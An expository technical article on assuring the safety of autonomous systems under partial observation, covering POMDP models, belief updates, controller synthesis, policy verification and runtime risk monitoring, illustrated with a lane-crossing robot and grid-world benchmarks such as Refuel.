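# Assuring the safety of autonomous systems that cannot fully observe their state: synthesis, verification and runtime monitoring

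## Acting on partial information and three ways to assure safety

An autonomous system chooses its own actions based on its sensor readings. Examples include delivery robots, aircraft autopilots, driverless cars and software agents that operate a computer for someone. Few of these systems can directly observe the facts their safety depends on. A program has to estimate the runway's position from a camera image. Radar misses some vehicles and reports others that are not there. Walls hide whatever is behind them. This condition, in which the readings do not determine the true state, is called partial observation.

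Engineers have three broad ways to assure the safety of such a system. Synthesis means computing a policy, or rule of behaviour, that meets a safety requirement by construction. Policy verification takes an existing policy, written or trained, and decides before deployment whether it meets the requirement. In runtime monitoring, a device reads observations as they arrive during operation and reports the current risk or raises an alarm.

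A small example illustrates all three. A robot has to cross a lane, and a vehicle is coming with probability 0.2. The robot's sensor reads either "vehicle" or "clear", and each reading is wrong with probability 0.1, whether or not a vehicle is there. If the robot crosses in front of a vehicle, they collide. Waiting is always safe, but it is unnecessary when the lane is empty. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that no vehicle arrives or leaves while the robot is looking.

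### States, actions and readings

The standard model for choosing actions whose outcomes depend on chance is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions and, for every state and action, a probability for each possible next state. In the lane example, the episode starts in one of two states, "vehicle coming" or "lane empty", and ends in one of three: collision, safely across, or waited. The robot can look, cross or wait. Looking yields a reading and does not change the lane. An MDP assumes that whoever picks the action can see the state. The lane would then pose no problem, because the robot would cross when the lane is empty.

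The word "Markov" refers to the further assumption that, given the present state, the past is irrelevant to predicting the future. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, describe this as a property of the model, not of the system. A modeller who finds that the past does matter can enlarge the states to include the relevant part of it.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) does not assume that the agent can see the state. It extends an MDP with a set of observations and, for each state, the probability of each observation. The agent's choice of action may depend only on past observations and actions. Boutilier and colleagues describe one extreme in which every state produces a unique observation, so the POMDP is an ordinary MDP, and another in which all states produce the same observation, so the agent can do no better than carry out a fixed list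 of actions. Most real sensors fall in between. The office robot in their running example has a sensor that detects waiting mail with probability 0.92 and reports mail in an empty box with probability 0.05. Outside the mailroom, it always reports "no mail". A table like this, which gives the probability of each output for each true state, is a perception error model. The lane sensor's model is very simple, with probability 0.9 for the right reading and 0.1 for the wrong one.

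Much of the verification literature uses a simpler definition, in which each state has exactly one observation. Norman, Parker and Zou adopt it in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* and point out that one can convert any POMDP with noisy sensors into this form with only polynomially more states. They also require that states with the same observation have the same available actions, because otherwise the available actions would distinguish states that the observation does not.

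Fixing a POMDP's policy removes the choice of actions and leaves a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which hidden states follow one another at random and produce visible observations. A runtime monitor does its calculations on this model.

### The belief

The belief is the probability distribution over states given everything observed and done so far. Hansen (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space*, gives the update in its standard form. Suppose the belief is *b*, the system takes action *a*, and observation *z* follows. The new probability of a state *s′* is then

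$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(z \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} \Pr(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)}{\Pr(z \mid b, a)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, before accounting for the new reading. The factor in front of the sum multiplies this by the probability that the state would produce the reading. The denominator is the total probability of the reading, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

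In the lane example, the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged, because looking does not move a vehicle. The belief that a vehicle is present starts at 0.2. The probability that a vehicle is present and the reading is clear is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the probability that the lane is empty and the reading is clear is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A clear reading therefore has probability 0.74 and lowers the belief to 0.02/0.74, about 0.027. A vehicle reading raises the belief to 0.18/0.26, about 0.69, so the lane is still empty in almost a third of such cases. One reading of each kind, in either order, returns the belief to exactly 0.2.

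Hansen calls the belief a sufficient statistic, meaning it summarises everything in the history that matters for choosing the best action. For example, a robot that has had one "clear" reading and one "vehicle" reading has the same belief as a robot that has not looked yet.

Some questions can be answered from the belief support alone, which is the set of states to which the belief gives non-zero probability. If the sensor can both miss a vehicle and report one that isn't there, no finite number of readings removes "vehicle coming" from the support. So if a collision must be impossible, not just improbable, the robot can only wait.

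### Policies and safety specifications

A policy chooses the next action based on the history of observations and actions. In an MDP, the best policy for reaching a target needs only the current state. In a POMDP, memory can improve a policy, and so can actions taken mainly to gain information. Norman and colleagues illustrate this with a maze in which a robot starts at a random place and perceives only the walls around it. Three of the corridor positions look identical. The shortest way to the target from the middle one is south, but the best policy sends the robot north from all three, because the walls at the northern end look different and let the robot work out where it is. The robot needs 4.3 moves on average to reach the target, compared with 3.9 for a robot that can see where it is.

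A machine has only finite memory, so its policy can be represented as a finite-state controller. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) defines this controller by a finite set of memory nodes, a starting node and two tables. The first table gives the probability of each action for every node and current observation. The second gives the probability of each next node, given the current node, the observation and the chosen action. In the lane example, a controller that crosses if the reading is clear can act on a single reading, but one that crosses only after two clear readings needs an additional node to record that the first was clear.

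A safety specification defines which states or runs the system must avoid, and with what probability. *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (Jansen, Junges and Katoen, 2022) gives the example of a satellite that switches between neighbouring orbits and must avoid collisions with probability 0.995. A common type is the reach-avoid specification, which requires that the probability of reaching a goal state without first entering a bad state exceed a threshold.

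A poorly chosen specification can favor the less careful robot. A robot that crosses without looking gets over safely with probability 0.8. If it must get one clear reading before crossing, the probability falls to 0.72, and if it must get two, to 0.648. A reach-avoid threshold of 0.7 would therefore accept the robot that never looks and reject the one that looks twice, because failing to arrive counts the same whether the robot waited or was hit. For the lane, it makes more sense to limit the collision probability, say to 0.01, and penalize needless waits, since without a penalty a robot that never moves would count as perfect.

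### The three problems

*M* denotes the POMDP, φ the safety specification, σ a policy, and *M*^σ the model that results when σ chooses every action. The three approaches each solve a different problem.

- Synthesis: given *M* and φ, is there an observation-based policy σ such that *M*^σ satisfies φ? If there is, produce one.
- Policy verification: given *M*, φ and a particular σ, does *M*^σ satisfy φ?
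- Runtime monitoring: given *M*^σ, a threshold λ and a trace τ (a finite sequence of observations from one run), does the risk of τ exceed λ?

The third problem needs a definition of risk. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, begin with a function *r* that assigns a risk to every state, for instance the probability of a crash within the next so many steps. The monitor cannot see the state, so it weighs these numbers by the belief after the trace:

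$$R(\tau) = \sum_{s} b_\tau(s)\, r(s)$$

This is the trace risk. Their full definition also covers systems in which some choices remain open, and takes the worst case over those choices. When the policy is fixed and everything else is left to chance, the definition reduces to the weighted sum.

In the lane example, let the limit on the probability of a collision be 0.01. Under the policy "cross if the reading is clear", a collision requires both a vehicle and a wrong reading. Verification therefore gives a collision probability of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, and the policy fails. A monitor on the same robot instead computes the risk after a clear reading. The robot is about to cross and will certainly collide if a vehicle is coming, so the trace risk equals the belief that one is coming, 0.027.

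Synthesis must search for a policy that meets the safety limit. With a single reading, the robot can cross always (collision probability 0.2), only after a vehicle reading (0.18), only after a clear reading (0.02) or never (0). Of these four policies, only never crossing meets the limit. A randomized policy can also meet it by crossing after a clear reading only half the time, which lowers the collision probability to 0.01 but raises the probability of a needless wait to 0.44. Taking a second reading works much better. If the errors are independent, crossing only after two clear readings gives a collision probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002. The probability of a needless wait rises from 0.08 with one reading to 0.152 with two, because either reading can be a false alarm.

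The result of synthesis depends on which policies the search allows. With up to three looks, the robot could cross if two out of three readings are clear. The collision probability is then 0.0056, still within the limit, and the probability of a needless wait falls to about 0.022. This policy needs a larger controller, with four looking nodes compared with two for the two-look policy.

### A fixed controller makes a Markov chain

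The multiplication that settled the verification problem is a special case of a general method. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Solving POMDPs by Searching the Space of Finite Policies*, prove that when a finite-state controller runs on a POMDP, the pairs of memory node and state form a Markov chain, a process that moves from one pair to the next with fixed probabilities and has no choices left in it. In their version of the controller the action depends on the node alone. One step goes like this. The controller, in node *n*, takes action *a* with probability ψ(*n*, *a*). The state moves from *s* to *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). The new state produces observation *o* with probability *B*(*s′*, *o*). The observation moves the controller to node *n′* with probability η(*n*, *o*, *n′*). Multiplying these and summing over everything that could have happened in between gives

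$$\Pr\big((n,s)\to(n',s')\big)=\sum_{a}\psi(n,a)\,T(s,a,s')\sum_{o}B(s',o)\,\eta(n,o,n')$$

The right-hand side does not depend on how the system reached (*n*, *s*), so the Markov property holds. The same is true when the action also depends on the current observation. In an example from Junges, Jansen and colleagues, the controller picks the action with probability 0.5, the action leads to the given state with probability 0.6, and the memory stays the same with probability 0.5, so the transition has probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15.

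Partial observation is no longer a difficulty here because the state was hidden only from the controller. An analyst working on the model can follow every pair, and the controller's tables already include the limits on what it can use.

The failure probability now follows from linear equations, one for each pair. Pairs in which the failure has happened get the value 1. Pairs from which no path leads to failure get 0. The analyst has to find these and set them to 0 first, since an end state that only loops back to itself would otherwise yield the equation *p* = *p*, which any number solves. For every other pair, as Jansen and colleagues set it out, the value is the average of its successors' values:

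$$p_x = \sum_{y} \Pr(x \to y)\, p_y$$

The controller for "cross if the reading is clear" has the nodes *look*, *cross* and *wait*. From (*look*, vehicle), the chain moves to (*cross*, vehicle) with probability 0.1 and to (*wait*, vehicle) with probability 0.9. Only the first leads to a collision, so *p*(*look*, vehicle) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. When the lane is empty, the collision probability is 0 at every node. Weighting these values by the initial probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.02, as before. For the two-look controller with a vehicle present, the collision probability is 0.1 at the second look and 0.01 at the first, so the overall probability is 0.002.

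Equations are needed mainly when the controller can return to an earlier node. Under the rule "keep looking until the reading is clear, then cross", a vehicle reading leads back to *look*. Let *p* be the probability of a collision when there is a vehicle in the lane. If the vehicle stays where it is, *p* = 0.1 + 0.9*p*, so *p* = 1. The sensor will eventually miss the vehicle, and the overall collision probability is 0.2, the same as if the robot crossed without looking. If instead the vehicle leaves before the next look with probability one half, and no other arrives, the equation becomes *p* = 0.1 + 0.45*p*. Then *p* is about 0.18 and the overall collision probability is about 0.036, which is still worse than looking once and giving up if the reading shows a vehicle.

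There is one equation for each pair of state and memory node, and Hansen notes that evaluating a controller this way takes low-order polynomial time. The method requires finite memory. A policy that stores the exact belief may need infinitely many nodes, which would make the chain infinite too.

### The verified figure is an average of monitored risks

Verification and monitoring gave 0.02 and 0.027 for the same robot. Both are right. The first number applies before the robot has looked, the second after a clear reading. A clear reading comes with probability 0.74 and carries a risk of 0.02/0.74. A vehicle reading comes with probability 0.26 and carries no risk, because this robot then waits. The average is

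0.74 × (0.02/0.74) + 0.26 × 0 = 0.02.

For any policy and any set of traces that covers all possibilities without overlap, the trace risks, weighted by the probabilities of the traces, add up to the failure probability that verification computes. This holds only if the state risk *r* accounts for what the controller will do next. A monitor that reported only the probability of a vehicle would show 0.027 after a clear reading and 0.69 after the other. The weighted average of these is 0.2, which is how often vehicles come, not how often this robot hits one. The trace risk after a clear reading therefore depends on the policy. For the robot that requires two clear readings, the trace risk after the first is 0.002/0.74, or 0.0027, because a second reading is still to come.

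A policy can meet a limit on average risk even though some of its crossings exceed that limit. The policy that crosses on two clear readings out of three has a verified collision probability of 0.0056, which is within the limit of 0.01. When its first two readings are clear, it crosses at a risk of 0.003. When one of the first two was "vehicle" and the third is clear, it crosses at a risk of 0.027, almost three times the limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit is for. The average is enough for an operator who cares about the yearly number of collisions, but one who wants no single crossing to be that dangerous needs a limit on each trace. Using the same number for both purposes can cause a policy to pass verification and still trigger alarms. If the specification allows 0.02 and the alarm threshold is also 0.02, "cross if the reading is clear" passes verification but sets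 off the alarm every time the robot is about to cross.

### When both readings fail for the same reason

The figure of 0.002 for two looks comes from multiplying 0.1 by 0.1, which is correct only if the second error is independent of the first. Suppose that all errors come from fog. One crossing in ten is foggy, and the sensor is always wrong in fog and always right in clear air. A single reading is still wrong 10% of the time, so tests of single readings would yield the same perception error model as before. But the second reading always repeats the first, so the collision probability of the two-look policy goes back up to 0.02.

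Fog that affects the sensor less severely also raises the collision probability. If the sensor errs in four of five readings in fog and one of 45 otherwise, the overall error rate is again 10%. The probability that both readings miss a vehicle is then about 0.064, compared with 0.01 if errors were independent. The collision probability is about 0.013, which exceeds the limit of 0.01 that the policy seemed to meet easily.

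The same mistake makes the monitor underestimate risk. In the extreme fog, the true risk after two clear readings is 0.027, but a monitor that assumes independent errors reports 0.003. This monitor is not cautious as defined in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026), which compares each monitor with an ideal one and requires that its reported risk not fall below the ideal value on any trace.

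The modeller can fix this by following Boutilier and colleagues' remark about enlarging the state. Making fog part of the state gives four starting states instead of two. Given the weather and the traffic, the readings are independent again, and the belief update and the linear equations apply unchanged. But someone has to supply numbers for how often fog occurs and how the sensor behaves in it, and no calculation on the smaller model can reveal that fog is missing. Synthesis is arguably the most vulnerable of the three approaches to this omission, because the search picks whichever policy performs best in the model. It chose the second look because the model treated the second error as independent.

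### Two meanings of "verification"

In the research literature, "POMDP verification" often does not mean checking a given policy. Norman and colleagues define it as deciding whether a property holds for all observation-based policies. They call synthesis, which is finding one policy for which the property holds, the dual problem.

In the lane example, "the collision probability is at most 0.02" is true of the policy "cross if the reading is clear", but it is false as a claim about all policies, because a robot that crosses without looking collides with probability 0.2. A claim about all policies makes sense when the designer does not control the open choices. Norman and colleagues mention security protocols, where an analysis may have to account for some of a participant's data being invisible from outside. Such a claim does not help someone who wants to know whether one particular controller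 is safe.

*Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the open-source model checker Storm, gives a numerical example from a fully observable model. A model checker is a program that computes whether, or with what probability, a model satisfies a formal property. The example models a children's board game in which the players gather fruit before a raven arrives. Under the policy that is best for winning the game, the players pick all the cherries in time with probability 0.7726, but the maximum over all policies is 0.9121. "Yes" is therefore the correct answer to "can the players get the cherries with probability 0.9?", but it does not guarantee that the policy they actually follow will achieve this.

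With partial observation, the two meanings also differ in difficulty. Deciding whether a claim holds for all policies amounts to searching for one that violates it, and with unlimited memory that search is undecidable, like synthesis itself. Storm therefore has no ordinary model-checking command for POMDPs and returns a lower and an upper bound. Norman and colleagues also compute such bounds. Their tool obtains one of the two by constructing a fixed finite-memory policy and solving the finite Markov chain that the policy induces. Checking a given finite-state controller on a given finite model is decidable because it reduces to solving linear equations.

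## A rover among hidden obstacles: computing a safe controller

The robot at the lane had so few policies that one could list them all and compare their collision probabilities. A robot that has to cross a whole map has far too many to list, so finding a safe one requires a search. Researchers test their search methods on grid worlds, which are small maps of square cells where a robot moves step by step with poor information about its position or surroundings.

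### The Refuel benchmark

In Refuel, a rover has to travel from one corner of a square grid to the opposite corner, with an obstacle on the diagonal between them. Every move uses energy, and the rover can recharge at stations on the map. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses a version in which the rover gets only noisy information about its position and battery level. In *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020), the rover's movement is also uncertain, so the same command can lead to different cells.

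A state records the rover's cell and its remaining charge. With a 6 × 6 grid and a battery of eight units, there are at most 36 × 9 = 324 combinations, and the model of Junges and colleagues has 270 states. These share 36 observations, so each observation matches 7.5 states on average. Under the reach-avoid specification, the rover must get to the far corner without ever entering the obstacle. Every move uses energy, and an empty battery also ends the trip. The rover must therefore weigh a detour to a station against the risk of driving near an obstacle when it is unsure of its own position.

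The other standard grid worlds hide different things. The table gives one instance of each from Junges and colleagues, with its number of possible belief supports.

| Benchmark | Task | What the robot perceives | States | Observations | Belief supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuel | Cross the grid without running out of energy | Noisy position and battery level | 270 | 36 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| Obstacle | Find the exit among fixed traps | Only whether the current cell is a trap or the exit | 37 | 4 | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
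| Rocks | Bring back a valuable rock, leave dangerous ones | A rock's type, for certain only from the next cell | 331 | 65 | 3.5 × 10⁵ |
| Evade | Reach a destination ahead of a faster agent | Nearby cells, or the whole grid if it stands still to scan | 4,232 | 2,202 | 1.1 × 10⁸ |
| Intercept | Meet an agent before it leaves the grid | Nearby cells and a central corridor | 4,705 | 2,002 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ |
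| Avoid | Keep away from patrols of uncertain speed | Partial information about the patrols | 5,976 | 3,300 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Obstacle is the clearest example of why the number of belief supports gets so large. It has only 37 states, but about 30 of them look identical, and a set of 30 states has 2³⁰ subsets, or roughly a billion. On an 8 × 8 grid, the model has 65 states and 2.9 × 10¹⁷ belief supports.

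### Why no algorithm answers every threshold question

Suppose a designer wants a controller that brings the rover to its goal with probability at least 0.9, and puts no limit on the controller's memory. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 1999 that no algorithm can decide in every case whether such a controller exists.

Their proof uses probabilistic automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves at random between finitely many states after each letter, and accepts the word if it ends in an accepting state, so each word has some probability of being accepted. A robot whose sensor always gives the same reading learns nothing as it moves, so its policy is just a list of actions, which corresponds to a word for the automaton. A final action, "stop", leads to the goal from the accepting states and to failure from all others. Choosing the list at random cannot beat the best single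 list. The robot can therefore reach its goal with probability at least λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability at least λ.

That question about words is undecidable, and an automaton that does arithmetic gives a compact proof. The proof starts from Post's correspondence problem, which Emil Post proved undecidable in 1946. Each instance of the problem is a finite set of tiles, each with one string on the top and another on the bottom. The player can use each tile as often as they like and must lay a row that reads the same along the top and the bottom. Suppose the strings consist of the blocks 01 and 11. Each string then defines a binary fraction. For example, 01 stands for 0.01 in binary, which is ¼. Because every string ends in 1, different strings give different numbers.

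An automaton can accept a string of binary digits with probability equal to the binary fraction they represent. At each digit it flips a fair coin. On heads it stops, accepting if the digit is 1 and rejecting if it is 0. On tails it moves to the next digit, or rejects if there are none left. The coin first lands heads at the *k*-th digit with probability 2⁻ᵏ, which is that digit's weight in the fraction.

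Let *x* be the number along the top of a row of tiles and *y* the number along the bottom. A second automaton flips a coin at the start to choose between accepting with probability *x* and accepting with probability 1 − *y*. Its overall acceptance probability is

$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-y) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-y),$$

which is ½ exactly when the two rows match. Finally, run two independent copies on the same tiles, and call it a success if the first copy accepts and the second rejects. The success probability is *p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds ¼ and equals ¼ only for *p* = ½. A single tile with 01 above 11, for example, gives *p* = ¼ and a success probability of 3/16. If stopping before the first tile counts as failure, the robot can succeed with probability at least ¼ exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that decided all threshold questions would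 therefore solve Post's puzzle, which is impossible.

The construction depends on hitting ¼ exactly, but the problem remains undecidable even if an approximate answer is enough, as Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies (2015) note in *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs*.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if any policy stays safe forever with probability above a threshold, some finite-state controller does too. The proof uses the set of beliefs from which a policy can guarantee safety. Outside this set, every policy has at least some fixed chance of disaster within a fixed number of steps, so a run that stays safe forever eventually enters the set with probability one. If the total probability of safe runs exceeds the threshold, so does the probability of safe runs that enter the set within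 some finite number of steps. A controller can store what to do for that many steps and then switch to a finite-memory policy that guarantees safety.

A program that tries larger and larger controllers will thus find a safe one if one exists. If none exists, it runs forever, and there is no general way to know when to stop it. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) likewise note in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* that the minimum amount of memory a controller needs is undecidable.

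### Asking for certainty

The problem becomes decidable if the designer uses an almost-sure reach-avoid specification, which requires the rover to reach the goal with probability one and enter a bad state with probability zero. Whether the rover can satisfy this specification depends only on the support of its belief, so one can replace the POMDP with an ordinary MDP whose states are the belief supports. Standard graph algorithms solve that MDP, but it can be exponentially larger than the original model. The problem is EXPTIME-complete, so an algorithm can solve it in exponential time, but none can solve every instance in polynomial time. The controller may also need exponentially many memory nodes.

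The computation must consider sets of states because a robot that knows only that it is in one of several states may be unable to guarantee success, even if it could do so from each state individually. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two states that look the same. In one, the robot must take an action *c* to carry on with its task, and in the other, *c* leads to a dead end. No policy guarantees success when the robot cannot tell the two states apart, although it could guarantee success from either if it knew its state.

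The designer gives up the ability to trade risk against usefulness. At the lane, the rover can rule out every collision only by waiting, so no policy satisfies "never collide and certainly get across". In return, the designer doesn't need transition probabilities. The modeller has to establish only whether the wheels can slip, not how often they do. However, the list of possible events must be complete, and adding one very unlikely event can mean that no policy satisfies the requirement any more.

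In practice, the exponential growth quickly becomes a problem. Junges and colleagues ran a model checker on the belief-support MDPs of twelve grid-world instances, and it solved three within the limit of 15 minutes each. Their own method avoids building these MDPs. It uses a SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a logical formula true, to assemble a policy from simple pieces. Each piece leads either to the goal or to a situation that an earlier piece can handle. This method found a policy for all twelve instances, taking two seconds for each of the two Refuel maps and just under ten minutes for the slowest instance.

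A policy that is certain to succeed from some states can also provide a probabilistic guarantee when the current state is uncertain. Zhou and colleagues compute sets of states from which a single policy is certain to succeed, then have a planner steer towards beliefs that put as much probability as possible on one such set. If the belief puts 0.7 on the set, following the corresponding policy succeeds with probability at least 0.7. The optimal probability of success may be higher, but 0.7 is a safe lower bound.

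### Limiting the controller's memory

Another restriction keeps the probability threshold and fixes the size of the controller. A deterministic controller needs one action and one next node for every pair of node and observation, so there are finitely many controllers with a given number of nodes. Checking one of them only requires solving the linear equations of the previous section. The problem is therefore in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Littman showed in 1994 that it is also NP-hard, even for controllers without memory, so there is probably no fast algorithm that always works.

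The number of controllers with a given number of nodes is finite but can be very large. With 36 observations and four actions, there are 4³⁶ controllers with one node, about 5 × 10²¹, and 8⁷² with two nodes, about 10⁶⁵.

Chatterjee and colleagues combine the two restrictions by asking whether some memoryless policy, possibly randomized, reaches the goal almost surely. They prove that this problem is also NP-complete and translate it into a formula for a SAT solver. Some variables describe which actions the policy may take in each state, and states that look alike must get the same actions. Other variables mark the states that the policy can reach, and a third group marks the states from which a path of at most *j* steps leads to the goal. The formula requires such a path from every reachable state. This is enough because a robot that always has some chance of arriving within a fixed number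 of steps will arrive with probability one. To allow policies with memory, they add a few memory nodes to the formula.

Less memory can mean a worse controller. In a nine-state POMDP from Bork and colleagues, the best memoryless policy reaches the marked state with probability 0.58. A policy that acts differently on its first move and is memoryless afterwards achieves 0.639. With unlimited memory, 0.65 is possible but 0.7 is not. If a search over small controllers finds nothing, this shows only that no controller of that size works. In tests by Junges and colleagues, the method of Chatterjee and colleagues found no policy on the 8 × 8 Obstacle map with two memory nodes. With five nodes it found one in 195 seconds, but someone first had to find the right number of nodes by trial.

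### Bounding what any controller can achieve

With either restriction, a designer still doesn't know how good the best unrestricted controller would be. Bork and colleagues built a method into the model checker Storm that computes an upper and a lower bound on the best achievable probability.

Storm starts from the belief MDP, whose states are the beliefs. The controller can always calculate its belief, so nothing in this MDP is hidden, but there are usually infinitely many beliefs. Storm therefore explores only some of them, working outwards from the initial one. At each belief where it stops, it approximates what would have followed. Assuming that the rover can see its true state from then on gives an upper bound on the best controller's performance, since no real controller can do better. Fixing some simple policy from then on gives a lower bound, since the best controller is at least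 as good.

Exploration alone can get stuck, for instance when beliefs approach a limit without reaching it. Bork and colleagues therefore also use an idea of Lovejoy's from 1991, and replace each belief by a mixture of beliefs from a fixed finite set. Suppose the rover believes that it is in cell A with probability ⅔ and in cell B with probability ⅓. This is the same as a ⅓ chance of being certain of A and a ⅔ chance of being undecided between the two at even odds. In the simplified model, the rover learns which of these two cases applies. Extra information cannot make the best controller worse, so the result is again an upper bound. Storm then adds beliefs to the finite set where the approximation is poor, and repeats the calculation.

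On a Refuel map with 208 states, a rover that saw everything would reach its goal with probability 0.98. For the rover with partial observation, the upper bound fell from 0.71 with a coarse set of beliefs to 0.67, where it met the lower bound, all within a minute. Partial observation therefore lowers the probability of success by almost a third, and no controller can avoid this loss. For a map with 470 states, the bounds were 0.45 and 0.58 when the computer ran out of memory, and for one with 892 states they were 0.43 and 0.83. A designer who requires a probability of at least 0.7 therefore knows that no controller can achieve it on the first two maps, but not whether one can on the third.

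A model's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to solve. Bork and colleagues solved a version of Rocks with 6,553 states exactly, but could not quite close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for a plain grid with 17 states.

### Checking as the inner step of the search

Most other practical methods propose a controller, verify it with a model checker, and use the result to propose a better one. Policy verification is therefore part of synthesis. Separating proposal from verification makes sense because checking a controller is much easier than finding one. The proposals can also come from an untrusted source, since a bad controller will fail the check. The methods differ mainly in how they generate candidates and how much information they extract from a failed check.

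PAYNT, a tool that Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues presented in 2021, searches through families of finite-state controllers, starting with small ones. It cannot check 5 × 10²¹ controllers one at a time, so it has to reject many at once. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2025) explains the principle with a beetle on a floor of coloured tiles, which must walk in the same direction on all tiles of the same colour. Suppose the search has chosen north for yellow, south for red and west for blue, but nothing yet for green. The model checker drops the rule for green and lets the beetle choose freely on each green tile. This turns the problem into an ordinary MDP, which is easy to solve. If the beetle misses the threshold even with this freedom, no single direction for green can meet it alongside the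 other three choices, and the search can discard all four completions together. In a problem with 36 observations and four actions, if the beetle fails this test when only six directions have been chosen, the search can discard 4³⁰ controllers, about 10¹⁸, in one step.

If the freer beetle meets the threshold, this reveals little, and the search must settle another direction. The method therefore works best when a few decisions determine whether a controller fails. Heck and colleagues use a logic solver to choose what to settle next, which also lets the designer add requirements on the controller's form, such as fitting into a small decision tree.

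Carr, Jansen, Topcu and their co-authors used machine learning to generate candidate controllers in a series of papers between 2019 and 2021. They trained a recurrent neural network, which carries a list of numbers from one step to the next as its memory, to choose actions from observations. These numbers can take infinitely many values, so the network does not directly yield a finite Markov chain. In their 2020 paper, they added a component that rounds the numbers to a few levels. Each combination of levels became a memory node of a finite-state controller, which a model checker could verify. When the controller failed, the researchers used the model checker's output to find the decisions responsible, then either allowed more memory or retrained the network on the situations where those decisions arose.

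A controller extracted from a recurrent network has the same guarantee as one from any other source once it has passed the check, as long as the robot runs the controller and not the network. Chakraborty and colleagues write that extracting controllers from recurrent networks gives no formal guarantee. This is true of the extraction itself, because the rounded controller may behave differently from the network.

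### Sampling a policy and learning an automaton from it

Chakraborty and colleagues take their candidates from an online planner, a program that simulates many possible futures from the current situation and recommends the next action. Such planners can handle large models but provide no guarantees. Their planner, DESPOT, also discounts future outcomes by a default factor of 0.95 per step, so a crash 50 steps ahead counts about 8% as much as an immediate one (0.95⁵⁰). Their method, CPLUS, builds a finite-state controller from DESPOT's recommendations and uses Storm to check the undiscounted probability.

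To turn advice about single situations into a controller, CPLUS adapts L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987 for learning a finite automaton from questions and corrections. CPLUS queries DESPOT for an action after various short histories and records the answers in a table. Histories that lead to the same recommendations in the table share a memory node. Storm then computes how safe the resulting controller is. If it is not safe enough, Storm returns a set of failing runs whose combined probability exceeds the threshold. CPLUS searches these runs for a point where DESPOT would have acted differently from the controller. That point reveals two histories that the controller wrongly treats as the same, and the next version gives them separate memory nodes.

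The paper's example is a grid of four columns and three rows in which the robot sees only the colour of its cell. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays put. It must stay on the grid and off the bad cells with probability above 0.7. DESPOT first recommends going right, and since the table contains nothing else yet, the first controller has one node and always goes right. Storm calculates that the robot then leaves the grid within four moves with probability 0.9⁴, about 0.66. On that run, DESPOT would have recommended going up after the third move. The next controller has four nodes: it goes right three times and then moves back and forth between two safe cells. All three moves to the right succeed with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so this controller meets the 0.7 requirement.

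Chakraborty and colleagues prove that this process ends with a correct controller if the planner's policy meets the threshold with some margin and is regular, meaning that some finite-state controller would make all the same choices. A planner that computes each choice afresh from the current belief need not be regular, because its choices may depend on infinitely many different beliefs. The theorem provides no test for regularity. If either condition fails, CPLUS may run forever, or it may give up because it finds no disagreement between the planner and a failing controller. It can still succeed, since it stops at the first controller that passes the check, even if the planner would have acted differently in some situations.

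They compared CPLUS with PAYNT and with Storm's belief exploration, and gave each ten minutes per problem. They ran CPLUS with two advisers, DESPOT and a policy that Storm had computed beforehand. The table shows some of the results. A dash means the tool found no controller that met the threshold. In the card games, the robot draws from a deck and has to guess which card is missing or occurs twice.

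| Problem | States | Threshold | CPLUS with DESPOT | CPLUS with Storm | PAYNT | Storm alone: value (time) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway | 16 | 0.99 | 78 s | 49 s | 1.4 s | 1.00 (0.01 s) |
| Hallway, 50 steps and a turn | 154 | 0.99 | 139 s | 23 s | – | 1.00 (1 s) |
| Missing card, deck of 5 | 306 | 0.5 | 45 s | 16 s | – | 0.85 (8 s) |
| Duplicate card, deck of 5 | 356 | 0.5 | – | – | – | 0.51 (93 s) |
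| Refuel, 6 × 6 | 270 | 0.5 | 5.0 s | 1.5 s | 0.07 s | 0.72 (289 s) |
| Rocks, 4 × 4 | 332 | 0.5 | 33 s | 16 s | 0.05 s | 1.00 (7 s) |

Of the fifteen problems in this group, CPLUS solved fourteen and PAYNT ten, and Storm's value reached the threshold in all fifteen. In a second group of problems, the robot had to stay safe forever on randomly generated grids with holes. Storm explored millions of beliefs on these grids but still returned a value of 0, because it could not guarantee safety beyond the point where it stopped exploring. PAYNT found a one-node controller within a hundredth of a second in almost every case. CPLUS solved all twenty grids at a threshold of 0.2, but at 0.5 its successes fell from five out of five on the 5 × 5 grids to none on the 20 × 20 grids.

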